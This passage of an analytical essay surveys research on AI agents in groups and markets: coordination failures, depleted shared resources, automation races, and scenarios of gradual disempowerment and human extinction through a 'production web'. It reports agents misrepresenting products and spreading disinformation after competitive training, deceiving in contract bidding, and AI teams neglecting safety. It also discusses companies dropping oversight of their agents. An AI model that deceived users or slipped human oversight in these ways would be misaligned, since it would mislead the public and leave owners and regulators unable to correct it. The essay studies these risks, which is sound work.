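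In the clinic, the agents may have been too reluctant to inconvenience other patients. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move someone else's routine appointment, then rebook and notify that person. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a day after the deadline instead. Missing information was part of the problem for some models. When the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, the GPT-5.6-sol team succeeded in 56.9 percent of cases, compared with 92.6 percent for its coordinator. The gap nearly closed when all the facts came in one call. But in 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed after several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

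Letting the agents message one another did not help either. Opus 5 agents that shared only the clinic's notes and calendar succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for those that could also send messages. Success rose to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5 with instructions never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Both rates were well above those for coordinators without the instructions.

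A fourth setting shows how bad timing can make a team fail. One user in a group sharing a food order or holiday booking makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message reached it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases without changes, 45.5 percent succeeded. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 percent, while letting only a lead place the order made hardly any difference.

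The coordinator is a demanding benchmark because it sees every request and favours no user. Competing firms would rarely give a shared agent that much information, let alone the power to decide for all of them.

### A crowded road and an idle server

Agents can also fail when they all act promptly and have the same information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. The agents were separate copies of one model, GPT-5.4 mini, and each wanted a short journey. If n of N drivers take a road, the journey takes

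20 + 80n/N minutes.

With 25 drivers on each road, everyone travels for 60 minutes. A driver who switched would share the other road with 25 others and take 61.6 minutes, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium. It also gives the lowest possible average travel time, and agents that looked after only their own users could stay there indefinitely.

The agents' average travel time depended on a daily message that they all received. It was 71 minutes when the message gave the previous day's travel times on both roads, and 64 minutes when it named the road that had been less crowded. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96 percent of the agents took the same road.

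This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched would be the fourth on the other road and take 26.4 minutes, saving 68.8 minutes. The agents saw their own recent travel times, yet on average only 7 percent of them changed roads from one round to the next. The researchers continued all ten runs to round 100, and the agents remained stuck in this outcome throughout.

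Each driver in this game slows the others down, which is an externality. A driver who leaves the crowded road saves the other 49 drivers another 68.8 minutes in total. But the driver's own saving is reason enough to move, so the externality doesn't explain why nobody does. The agents seem to have expected the others to take the advertised road, and since they were copies of one another, they all avoided it. This is a clear example of the correlated mistakes that Hadfield and Koh describe.

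The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the advertised road more after the warning, but their journeys took only about 3 and 5 minutes longer, respectively. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it reasoned before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. Newer models are not always safer. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. The prompts may have encouraged these behaviors, because they all asked the agents to consider how others might react to the same information.

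People did much better under the same warning. Groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes, apparently because some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it. The researchers then mixed people and agents:

| Agents among 20 drivers | Average journey, people | Average journey, agents | Average journey, everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
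| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

In the groups with 10 or 15 agents, people gradually learned to take the road that the agents avoided. If 15 agents take one road and 5 people take the other, the formula gives journeys of 80 and 40 minutes, close to the observed times. A single agent that switched roads would have cut its journey to 44 minutes. With 10 agents, the overall average was almost normal, although the agents' journeys were 9 minutes longer than the people's. If the agents had been choosing for real users, those who delegated the choice would have had longer journeys, which would have made journeys faster for those who did not.

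The same researchers found the opposite error with two computer servers. The agents rushed to the server they knew was working and left the other idle, whereas on the road they had avoided spare capacity because they expected a crowd. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to finish before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as down.

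The agents first had to discover that server A was working. In one test, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never tried A in 1,152 decisions made without being told that it could recover. After the researchers added 69 words explaining that recovery was possible, up to 99 percent of the agents tried A, depending on the model and the layout of the report. An agent that tests A can help all the others, who learn from its success, but before the explanation was added, these agents did not test it even for their own benefit.

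In the next test, nine agents had one round left to choose between server A, which could take six jobs, and server B, which could take two. All of them saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. Sending seven agents to A and two to B would have finished eight jobs, but four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, which finished six and left B idle. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B, so, as on the road, an agent could have helped its user by switching. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and finished only 4.9 on average.

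The agents in both experiments failed to coordinate, but an agent would have gained immediately by switching alone, unlike a firm stuck with the old data format in the earlier example.

Agents with the same model and the same information choose with the same probabilities. If each of the nine agents picked A independently with the best possible probability, about 74 percent, they would finish 7.4 jobs on average. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it. The average number of jobs finished rose from 6 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving every agent the same number made Sol's result worse, because its agents still chose alike. Haiku sent every job to A whatever numbers it received.

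Labels alone may not be enough either. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that two identical agents called "Leader" and "Follower" kept reaching for the same objects when they should have divided them. The agents did much better when prompted to work out a division of labour from the task and their roles.

### Shared stocks that run down

Overusing the roads and servers today leaves tomorrow's capacity unchanged, but overfishing leaves fewer fish to reproduce. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, an early test of how language models manage a renewable resource. Groups of agents shared the resource and could discuss how much to take. Even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54 percent of runs, and communication was the key to success.

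Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, repeated the fishery experiment with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents fish for twelve rounds, and each needs 7 units a round. The remaining fish double every round, up to a limit of 100, so the group can take 50 a round forever and needs only 35. Yet all five agents avoided starvation in only 52.5 percent of runs. On the less strict test of whether the fishery lasted with at least one agent still active, 72.5 percent of runs succeeded, which suggests some progress since 2024.

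When the agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, the group avoided starvation in 75 percent of runs, though the improvement is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The laws hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. The agents often drafted laws to expel someone but voted them down. In a controlled vote on one such law, 8 percent of votes were in favour when a preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent were in favour when the expulsion was delayed until a later round.

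Overuse of a shared stock can result from an externality or from impatience. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes. Four agents that cannot communicate each supply one electricity user from a shared reserve, which refills fastest when it is half full. Each agent is told to keep its own user supplied for as long as the run lasts, and that heavy use can reduce everyone's future capacity. GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed and overdrew it when it could not.

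The researchers then calculated what purely self-interested players would do in the same situation. Players who gave each round 95 percent of the weight of the previous one would preserve the reserve, while players who used 90 percent would drain it about as badly as the language models did. Impatience could therefore plausibly explain much of the damage, and an owner who wanted a reliable supply would have reason to correct that impatience. The calculation is approximate and considers only players who follow a fixed policy, so it doesn't prove that the externality was harmless.

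*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of obedient agents doing collective harm. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for users who wanted either a selfish or a public-spirited assistant. In one of their games, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. Each player ends up with 2 units if everybody contributes and 1 if nobody does. In a group of 64, a player gets back only 2/64 of a unit from its own contribution, so keeping the unit is the dominant strategy in any single round. In a group of four, the player gets back half a unit, so contributing is a smaller sacrifice.

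The researchers let 512 simulated users copy the instructions of others who had earned more. In groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate all three games. The table shows the resulting welfare on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributing to a common pot | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster if enough players contribute | 57 | 23 |
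| Harvesting a shared resource | 91 | 15 |

The assistants mostly behaved as their users had asked, and the users changed their instructions because selfish instructions benefited them more. All four premises of the argument in the previous section hold in this experiment, but it was designed that way. The players were anonymous and could not talk, build reputations or make agreements. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often real markets have this structure, but they suggest that current models will not correct it on their own.

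### Competing for customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers train models to compete for customers, voters and social media readers. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version, and the other also taught it to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou prompted the models to be truthful and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or harmful content.

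Models that won more often after training usually also misbehaved more often. After Llama was trained on readers' comments, its sales pitches won 55.9 percent of contests against the untrained version, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 percent of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

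Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases highlighted in the study. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent as the posts became more popular. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40 to 57 percent, although the pitches won hardly any more contests. The 6.3 percent gain in sales and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing that appear together in the abstract come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3 percent gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent.

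Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original's in 56.2 percent of choices, so the gain in persuasion extended beyond simulated readers. If every seller trained its model this way, each would return to roughly its old share of sales, but the extra misrepresentation would remain. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears this harm unless a court holds the company liable. The harm is an externality, but the agents had also broken an instruction. As with Mark's recommendation system, whether breaking it was a failure of direct alignment depends on what the seller really wanted.

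Later experiments support the general concern but make the cause less certain. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts, and the rate of deception was above 84 percent before they had adapted to competition. Agents that were allowed to deceive made up more but were no more likely to win. Deceptive strategies began to win more contracts once the agents could rewrite their own instructions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), one set of market conditions favoured agents that used fewer tokens and gave less accurate answers. Nobody had told the agents how payment worked, so a market can reward poor work even when no agent is aiming for it.

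Financial trouble doesn't always make agents more dishonest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that misaligned messages were not detectably more common among agents with falling revenue, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that a system of warranties almost eliminated sellers' deception when they faced higher platform fees or heavy debts. During a price war, the warranties lost most of this effect and deception returned to about the level in a market with only reputation scores, so price competition may weaken protections that customers need.

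### From users to firms

Most of these agents worked for users rather than firms, and the differences between the two could make the harm larger or smaller. A firm can go bankrupt, sign contracts, build a reputation and replace an agent that performs badly. It can also hide its plans from rivals, or agree with them to raise prices. Other experiments have tested taxes and contracts on learning agents, but almost all the remedies here were changes to instructions, information or software. A platform that serves all the users could easily make these changes, but competing firms would first have to agree on who runs the platform.

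The choice of models is another limitation. Nearly all come from a few developers, and several experiments used small, cheap models that an owner might not choose to run a serious business. Cost is one reason for using small models, since running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with a team of separate Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Most groups also consisted of copies of a single model, whereas competing firms may use different ones.

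An automated firm may itself be a team of agents, which can make it unclear which agent is responsible for what the firm does. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 12 consulting and software tasks, such teams were better than single agents at reaching business goals but followed ethical rules less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task set targets for both safety and cost, and no program could meet both. Programs built by nine Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by one agent.

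These agents shared one goal, so they had no rival users to favour. Each tended to stay within its own part of the work and was less likely to test the whole system or fix a danger it noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Mutual review and group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent authority to enforce them. A firm's owner can make that change, but separate firms have no common superior to impose it.

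The closest test of competing automated firms is *CEO Arena* (2026), in which language models run companies in a simulated market. Of 216 companies, 145 finished with a negative score and 16 went bankrupt. The experiment also measured how each model affected its seven competitors, compared with a simple rule-based program running the same company. A company run by GPT-6 Astra did about $116,000 better than it did under the program, and its competitors did about $350,000 better in total. These figures exclude customers, who would be worse off if the extra profit came from higher prices.

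## Networks of automated companies trading with each other

Automated companies can be each other's customers as well as competitors. A group of them that produced everything its members needed could keep growing without human workers or buyers. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) calls such a group a production web, and tells a story in which one such web drives humanity to extinction, though no single company or program is responsible.

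### How the web forms

The story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow, work and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them and settle quarrels between employees. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies even replace their chief executives with it.

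The most automated companies can make deals faster than the rest, and they form a small economy by trading with each other. Together they supply raw materials, land, buildings, electricity, and factories whose robots can make almost anything. One company develops a program that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the network have no human workers left, and the former workers have received generous retirement packages.

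At first people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they would normally audit. Lawsuits fail because competition law is mainly concerned with harm to consumers, and these consumers pay less than ever. Board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

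All this requires management software far better than anything on sale in 2026. The fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' November trial made twelve sales in total, too few to pressure anyone to copy them. But pressure could come earlier from companies that still employ people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win business and their work gradually comes to reflect different values from that of people working without AI, the change could begin while every company still has human staff.

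### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch tells four versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves rather than lose the companies' business. In the fastest, programs start by brokering deals in a new digital currency, and about a year later some of them are building factories that build more factories.

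He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. In the production web, competition to produce more keeps the process going by rewarding whoever automates next, whether a manager, an engineer or a bank.

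A process like this is hard to stop by correcting one agent at a time. Suppose ten companies are the same size. Nine hold regular board meetings to review what their agents are doing, which limits their growth to 15 percent a year. The tenth has stopped holding meetings and grows by 20 percent a year. Its share of the total rises from 10 percent to 21 percent in twenty years, and to 48 percent in fifty. Reforming nine of the ten companies therefore only delays the result, and reforming the tenth would stop it only until another company dropped its meetings.

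Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down particular systems will not be enough, and may be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete. Similarly, it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member not to go with the others. A rule that made all ten companies hold meetings would remove the advantage of skipping meetings. Critch still sees work on individual agents as valuable and probably necessary. He also does not think every such process is bad, since competition among regulators to find better safety rules might protect people.

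Four stories with the same ending are weak evidence that the ending is hard to avoid, since one person wrote them all. The argument depends on competition pushing companies to the last step, which several AI researchers questioned in the comments on Critch's post.

### Disobedient agents or boards that cannot agree

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, objected that the systems in the story are misaligned in the usual sense, because they do not serve their owners. Kosoy agreed that obedient agents with different owners might harm one another, but did not think the story described such a case. Kosoy added that agents that served their owners well could also help design whatever methods of cooperation the owners needed.

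Paul Christiano pressed the same point by asking about particular decisions. He argued that a company that served its shareholders would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. He asked why it would "maximise production" for its own sake, and why its agents wouldn't work as hard to secure food and oxygen, if these were running out, as they did to build factories. He also asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was coming.

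Critch answered that the boards would have given up those conversations themselves. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The board finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the chief executive to carry on without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop giving up oversight in this way, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Critch thinks the main failure is in the bargaining between the boards.

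In a simple game with invented numbers, two companies are each worth 100 to their owners if both boards hold review meetings. A company without meetings is faster and takes business worth 30 from a rival that still has them. But its unsupervised agent does things the owners would have stopped, which costs them 15.

| | B keeps its meetings | B drops its meetings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps its meetings | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 115 |
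| A drops its meetings | A 115, B 70 | A 85, B 85 |

Dropping the meetings is a dominant strategy, so both companies end up at 85. As Critch says, an agreement to keep the meetings would save each company 15. But this loss comes from leaving the agents unsupervised, so better alignment could also reduce it. If the agents were aligned well enough to reduce the loss to 1, both boards would still drop their meetings, and each company would be worth 99. Either the agreement or better alignment would therefore protect the owners, but neither would help people outside the two companies, because an agent can be perfectly owner-aligned without being socially aligned.

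Christiano and Critch also use the word "aligned" differently. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly aligned as fully aligned. He notes that 1 to the millionth power is 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero. This comparison fits errors that compound, but many business errors do not, and a good agent would notice some of its own errors. For Christiano, a standard example of misalignment is an agent that pleases the board at each step while moving steadily away from what the board really wants. He would not call an agent nearly aligned if its owner had to check every day to stop it from keeping the owner's property.

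To make his case, Critch would have to describe a decision that is best for a company's owners, given what other companies are doing, but still takes resources away from people generally. He would also have to explain why owners who could see this happening would not agree to stop. Christiano and Kosoy would have to show that agents can work unsupervised for long periods, in situations their owners never foresaw, and still use the proceeds as the owners would wish.

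### How quickly generous owners would lose ground

Christiano also doubted that companies with no interest in people would quickly outcompete the rest. Their obvious advantage is that they can reinvest all their income, while owners who care about people spend some of theirs on people. If the economy as a whole saves 99 percent of its income and one party saves 95 percent, Christiano says, that party's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

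The loss is smaller if everybody earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. The party's wealth then grows by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900.

A party that began with 1 percent of the world's wealth would still have about 0.69 percent of an economy 10,000 times as large, a loss of nearly a third of its share. This strengthens Christiano's point. Growth of that size would take about 310 years at 3 percent a year.

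A party that saved only half its income would keep about 1 percent of its original share. But Christiano expects that keeping people safe and comfortable will take only a small part of income in a very rich economy. If people's needs cost a fixed amount, a party that spends 5 percent of its income on them at the start could put 5 percent of its wealth in a fund, meet those needs from the returns forever, and reinvest everything else. The plan fails if the prices of food, land and energy rise faster than the fund grows.

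The calculation also assumes that everyone's investments do equally well. Critch's boards drop their meetings to grow faster, which is a different advantage from saving more. If meetings reduce a company's growth rate by a tenth, it grows about 4,000-fold while the economy grows 10,000-fold, and it loses 60 percent of its share of the economy. If they halve its growth rate, it loses 99 percent. Christiano's argument therefore shows that a company can be generous and lose little of its share, but leaves open how much it would lose by supervising its agents, which depends on how much supervision they need.

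Owners who care about people could invest in the fastest companies and spend the returns on people. Critch expects many to do so, and thinks they would lose control as a result. Investing in companies devoted to growth, or copying them, would create more such companies, and he thinks these could cooperate easily because they share the same goal. Christiano asked why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would do worse than a competitor that sold them. Critch replied that fast negotiators might agree to charge each other less when both gained, but companies whose owners care about people could make the same deals. He never gave a convincing example of cooperation that favoured only the companies devoted to growth, and this remains the weakest part of his argument.

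### Countries that compete for companies

Governments could make up for unequal growth with taxes. Christiano noted that taxes already move wealth from high savers to low savers, in amounts far larger than the difference in his example. In the version of Critch's story with automated banks, though, governments compete to attract the companies. They first demand detailed spending reports from the companies, but some countries then loosen their rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose their importance.

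The river example shows how this could happen even when all the harm stays inside the country that allows it. Suppose two countries each have a river and one firm with a = 12, and each firm's profit stays in the country where it operates. If a country limits its firm to 8 units, the firm earns 64 and costs the residents 32, for a net gain of 32. Without a limit, the firm earns 72 and costs the residents 48, which reduces the country's net gain to 24.

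If the firms can move freely and only one country drops its limit, both firms go there because each earns an extra 8. That country gains 48 and the other gains nothing. If both countries drop their limits, the firms stay where they are and each country gains 24. Dropping the limit is therefore a dominant strategy for both governments, even though each would gain 32 if both kept their limits.

The limits stay in place if moving costs a firm more than 8, or if the two countries make a treaty they can enforce. Critch mentions policy research showing that competition over standards has sometimes raised them or left them at a middle level. His story gives no evidence that countries would loosen their rules for automated companies in particular, so this step is possible, but nobody has measured how likely it is.

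Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, thought that the major governments would stop the process. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. The powers are few enough to negotiate with each other, and rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman compared the problem to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders act to save themselves, and contrasted it with climate change.

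Shulman made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers can react. He also conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. His argument depends on warnings arriving while governments can still act, and on leaders believing them. He expected an AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal to be at least passable at forecasting the risk of a catastrophic war. Another commenter replied that leaders might wrongly trust an AI in military matters because it had done well elsewhere.

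Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would loosen control over their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single system. By 2024, he estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control to AI and become extinct as a result. These figures are personal judgments and don't come from a model or data set.

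### Gradual disempowerment

Shulman's argument relies on governments whose leaders want to protect themselves and can still control what the state does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions how long ordinary people could rely on such governments. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials willing to carry out orders. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases, and AI could remove that dependence. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

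Critch's story is mainly about companies, while Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the state and culture. When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace more people. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone.

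Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Redistribution could keep people fed, but a government that gives its citizens money made by AI, and no longer needs taxes from their work, gains power over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

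Tom Davidson disputed much of this in some rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people will lose their wages, but some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition among easily copied programs should push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. Davidson expects wealth and power to become concentrated in a few hands, but guesses that with well-aligned AI, everyone losing control is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

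To avoid permanent dependence on the state, Davidson also suggests that a government could tax AI once, give everyone a share of the proceeds to invest, and let them spend only the returns. Kulveit replied that property rights would still depend on the state to enforce them. Another reply was that people who still have work can live on their wages if they lose their savings, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. A one-time grant would therefore reduce the government's everyday power over its citizens but leave them very vulnerable if it took the money back.

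Kulveit doubted that formal ownership and office would continue to give people real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew the same could happen to them. The British example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor support for the idea that control could be lost peacefully and unnoticed.

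*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People interpret new technology, organise against it and change course, sometimes before it arrives. A society that slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be historically unusual. This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but opposition can fail. In Critch's version with automated banks, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war to do it.

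### Which of these harms a price could reach

The resource depletion at the end of Critch's story is an ordinary externality, and charging companies the cost their resource use imposes on others would reduce it. The charge would work even if a company's agents cared only about production, as long as they had to pay it from limited funds.

A charge could also keep the boards in the game above from dropping their meetings. Dropping them gains a company 15 whatever its rival does, so any charge above 15 would be enough. Setting the right charge would be hard, because the game leaves out customers, who may benefit from faster companies. If customers gained more than the owners lost, slowing the companies down would be a mistake. The government would also have to tell a real review from a meeting at which the board approves everything unread.

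Being outbid for necessities is different because it is mostly a pecuniary effect, one that works through prices. Suppose a village can pay 10 to grow food on a field, and an AI company offers 15 to build a data centre there. If the villagers own the field, they can rent it out, buy food elsewhere and have money left over, but if somebody else owns it, they may go hungry. In both cases the field goes to the use worth the most money, so a tax equal to the external cost would be zero. The villagers need income or land, which is a matter of distribution.

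All these charges require a government that can observe what companies do and make them pay. In the river example, the right limit or charge prevents a deadweight loss of 80. Suppose each of the ten firms could save 1 in bank fees by switching to untraceable payments, and each switch reduced the government's chance of enforcing the rule by 10 percentage points. Each switch would then collectively cost everyone an expected 8. This is also an externality, and a charge of 8 on untraceable payments would prevent it. But the government has to impose the charge early, because once all ten firms have switched, it can't collect any charge.

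Liability depends on working institutions in the same way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes holding AI agents liable through a special kind of corporation with human owners, but leaves some kinds of disempowerment to political safeguards. Courts can award damages for a polluted river, but they have no comparable remedy for citizens whose government no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues list progressive taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight among possible measures, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost under a rule, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that adopts strict rules on its own may fall behind countries where people have less control. In the river example, a firm with a = 12 would gain 8 by evading the best limit and 72 by evading a complete ban. A government losing its power to enforce rules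 could therefore probably maintain the limit longer than the ban.

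## Automation that removes customers as well as workers

The companies in Critch's production web don't need human buyers because they sell to each other. Most real companies sell to people who live on wages, so a company that replaces its staff with AI also takes income away from some company's customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms will therefore automate more than is good for their own owners, even if every owner foresees the problem. Of the remedies the paper compares, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects this excess automation.

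The mathematics is easy to check. Most of the disagreement is about whether the money that laid-off workers stop spending is lost to the economy or reaches businesses by another route.

### The saving and the lost sales

In the model, N identical firms compete in one sector, each with the same number of tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and an AI system does it for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. The more a firm has already automated, the more it costs to integrate AI into the next task. A firm that automates a share α of its tasks pays integration costs of kα²/2, averaged over all its tasks, where k measures how quickly these costs rise.

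Laid-off workers recover a share η of their lost wages from new jobs, benefits or other sources. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

All N firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N. Apart from a constant, its profit per task is

α(s − ℓ/N) − kα²/2 − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of the other firms' automated shares).

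A small increase in α adds s − ℓ/N − kα per unit to the firm's profit, so the firm raises α until this reaches zero, at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. Its rivals' choices lower its profit by an amount that doesn't depend on its own α, so this choice is a dominant strategy.

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss ℓ and stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k. This is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k lower than the rate they choose separately. These formulas apply when both rates lie between 0 and 1. If a formula gives a rate below 0, firms automate nothing, and if it gives a rate above 1, they automate everything.

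Suppose there are seven firms with 100 tasks each, and that w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. Automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales, of which the firm itself loses 0.05. Each firm automates 65 tasks, although the firms together would do best if each automated 35. Compared with no automation, each firm gains 1.6 at 65 tasks and would gain 6.1 at 35. Each layoff also costs a worker 0.7, so the extra 30 layoffs at each firm cost its workers another 21.

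A firm that cut back to 35 tasks on its own would lose 4.5 and save each of the other six firms 1.5. If all seven cut back, each would still lose 4.5 but would gain 9 from the others' restraint. As in the river example, the firms harm one another, and an agent that serves its owner perfectly will choose 65 tasks.

The trap is clearest when integration costs nothing. If AI costs 0.8 per task and a worker costs 1, a firm that automates a task saves 0.2 and loses 0.05 in its own sales, for a net gain of 0.15. All seven firms therefore automate everything. Together they lose 0.35 in sales for every 0.2 they save, so each ends up 15 worse off than if none had automated.

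### More competitors, better AI and lower wages

In this model, competition makes the problem worse, although it usually stops firms from exploiting their customers. With more competitors, each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales it causes. Only the number of firms changes in the table, and the other figures are the same as in the example.

| Number of firms | Tasks each firm automates | Jointly best number | Gain per firm over no automation |
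| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 35 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 65 | 35 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 69.7 | 35 | 0.1 |

With very many firms, each automates 70 tasks, twice the best number, and the gain from automation disappears. Letting more firms enter the market doesn't help, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss its automation causes. A monopolist chooses the best number because it bears the whole loss, though a monopoly would have other drawbacks for customers.

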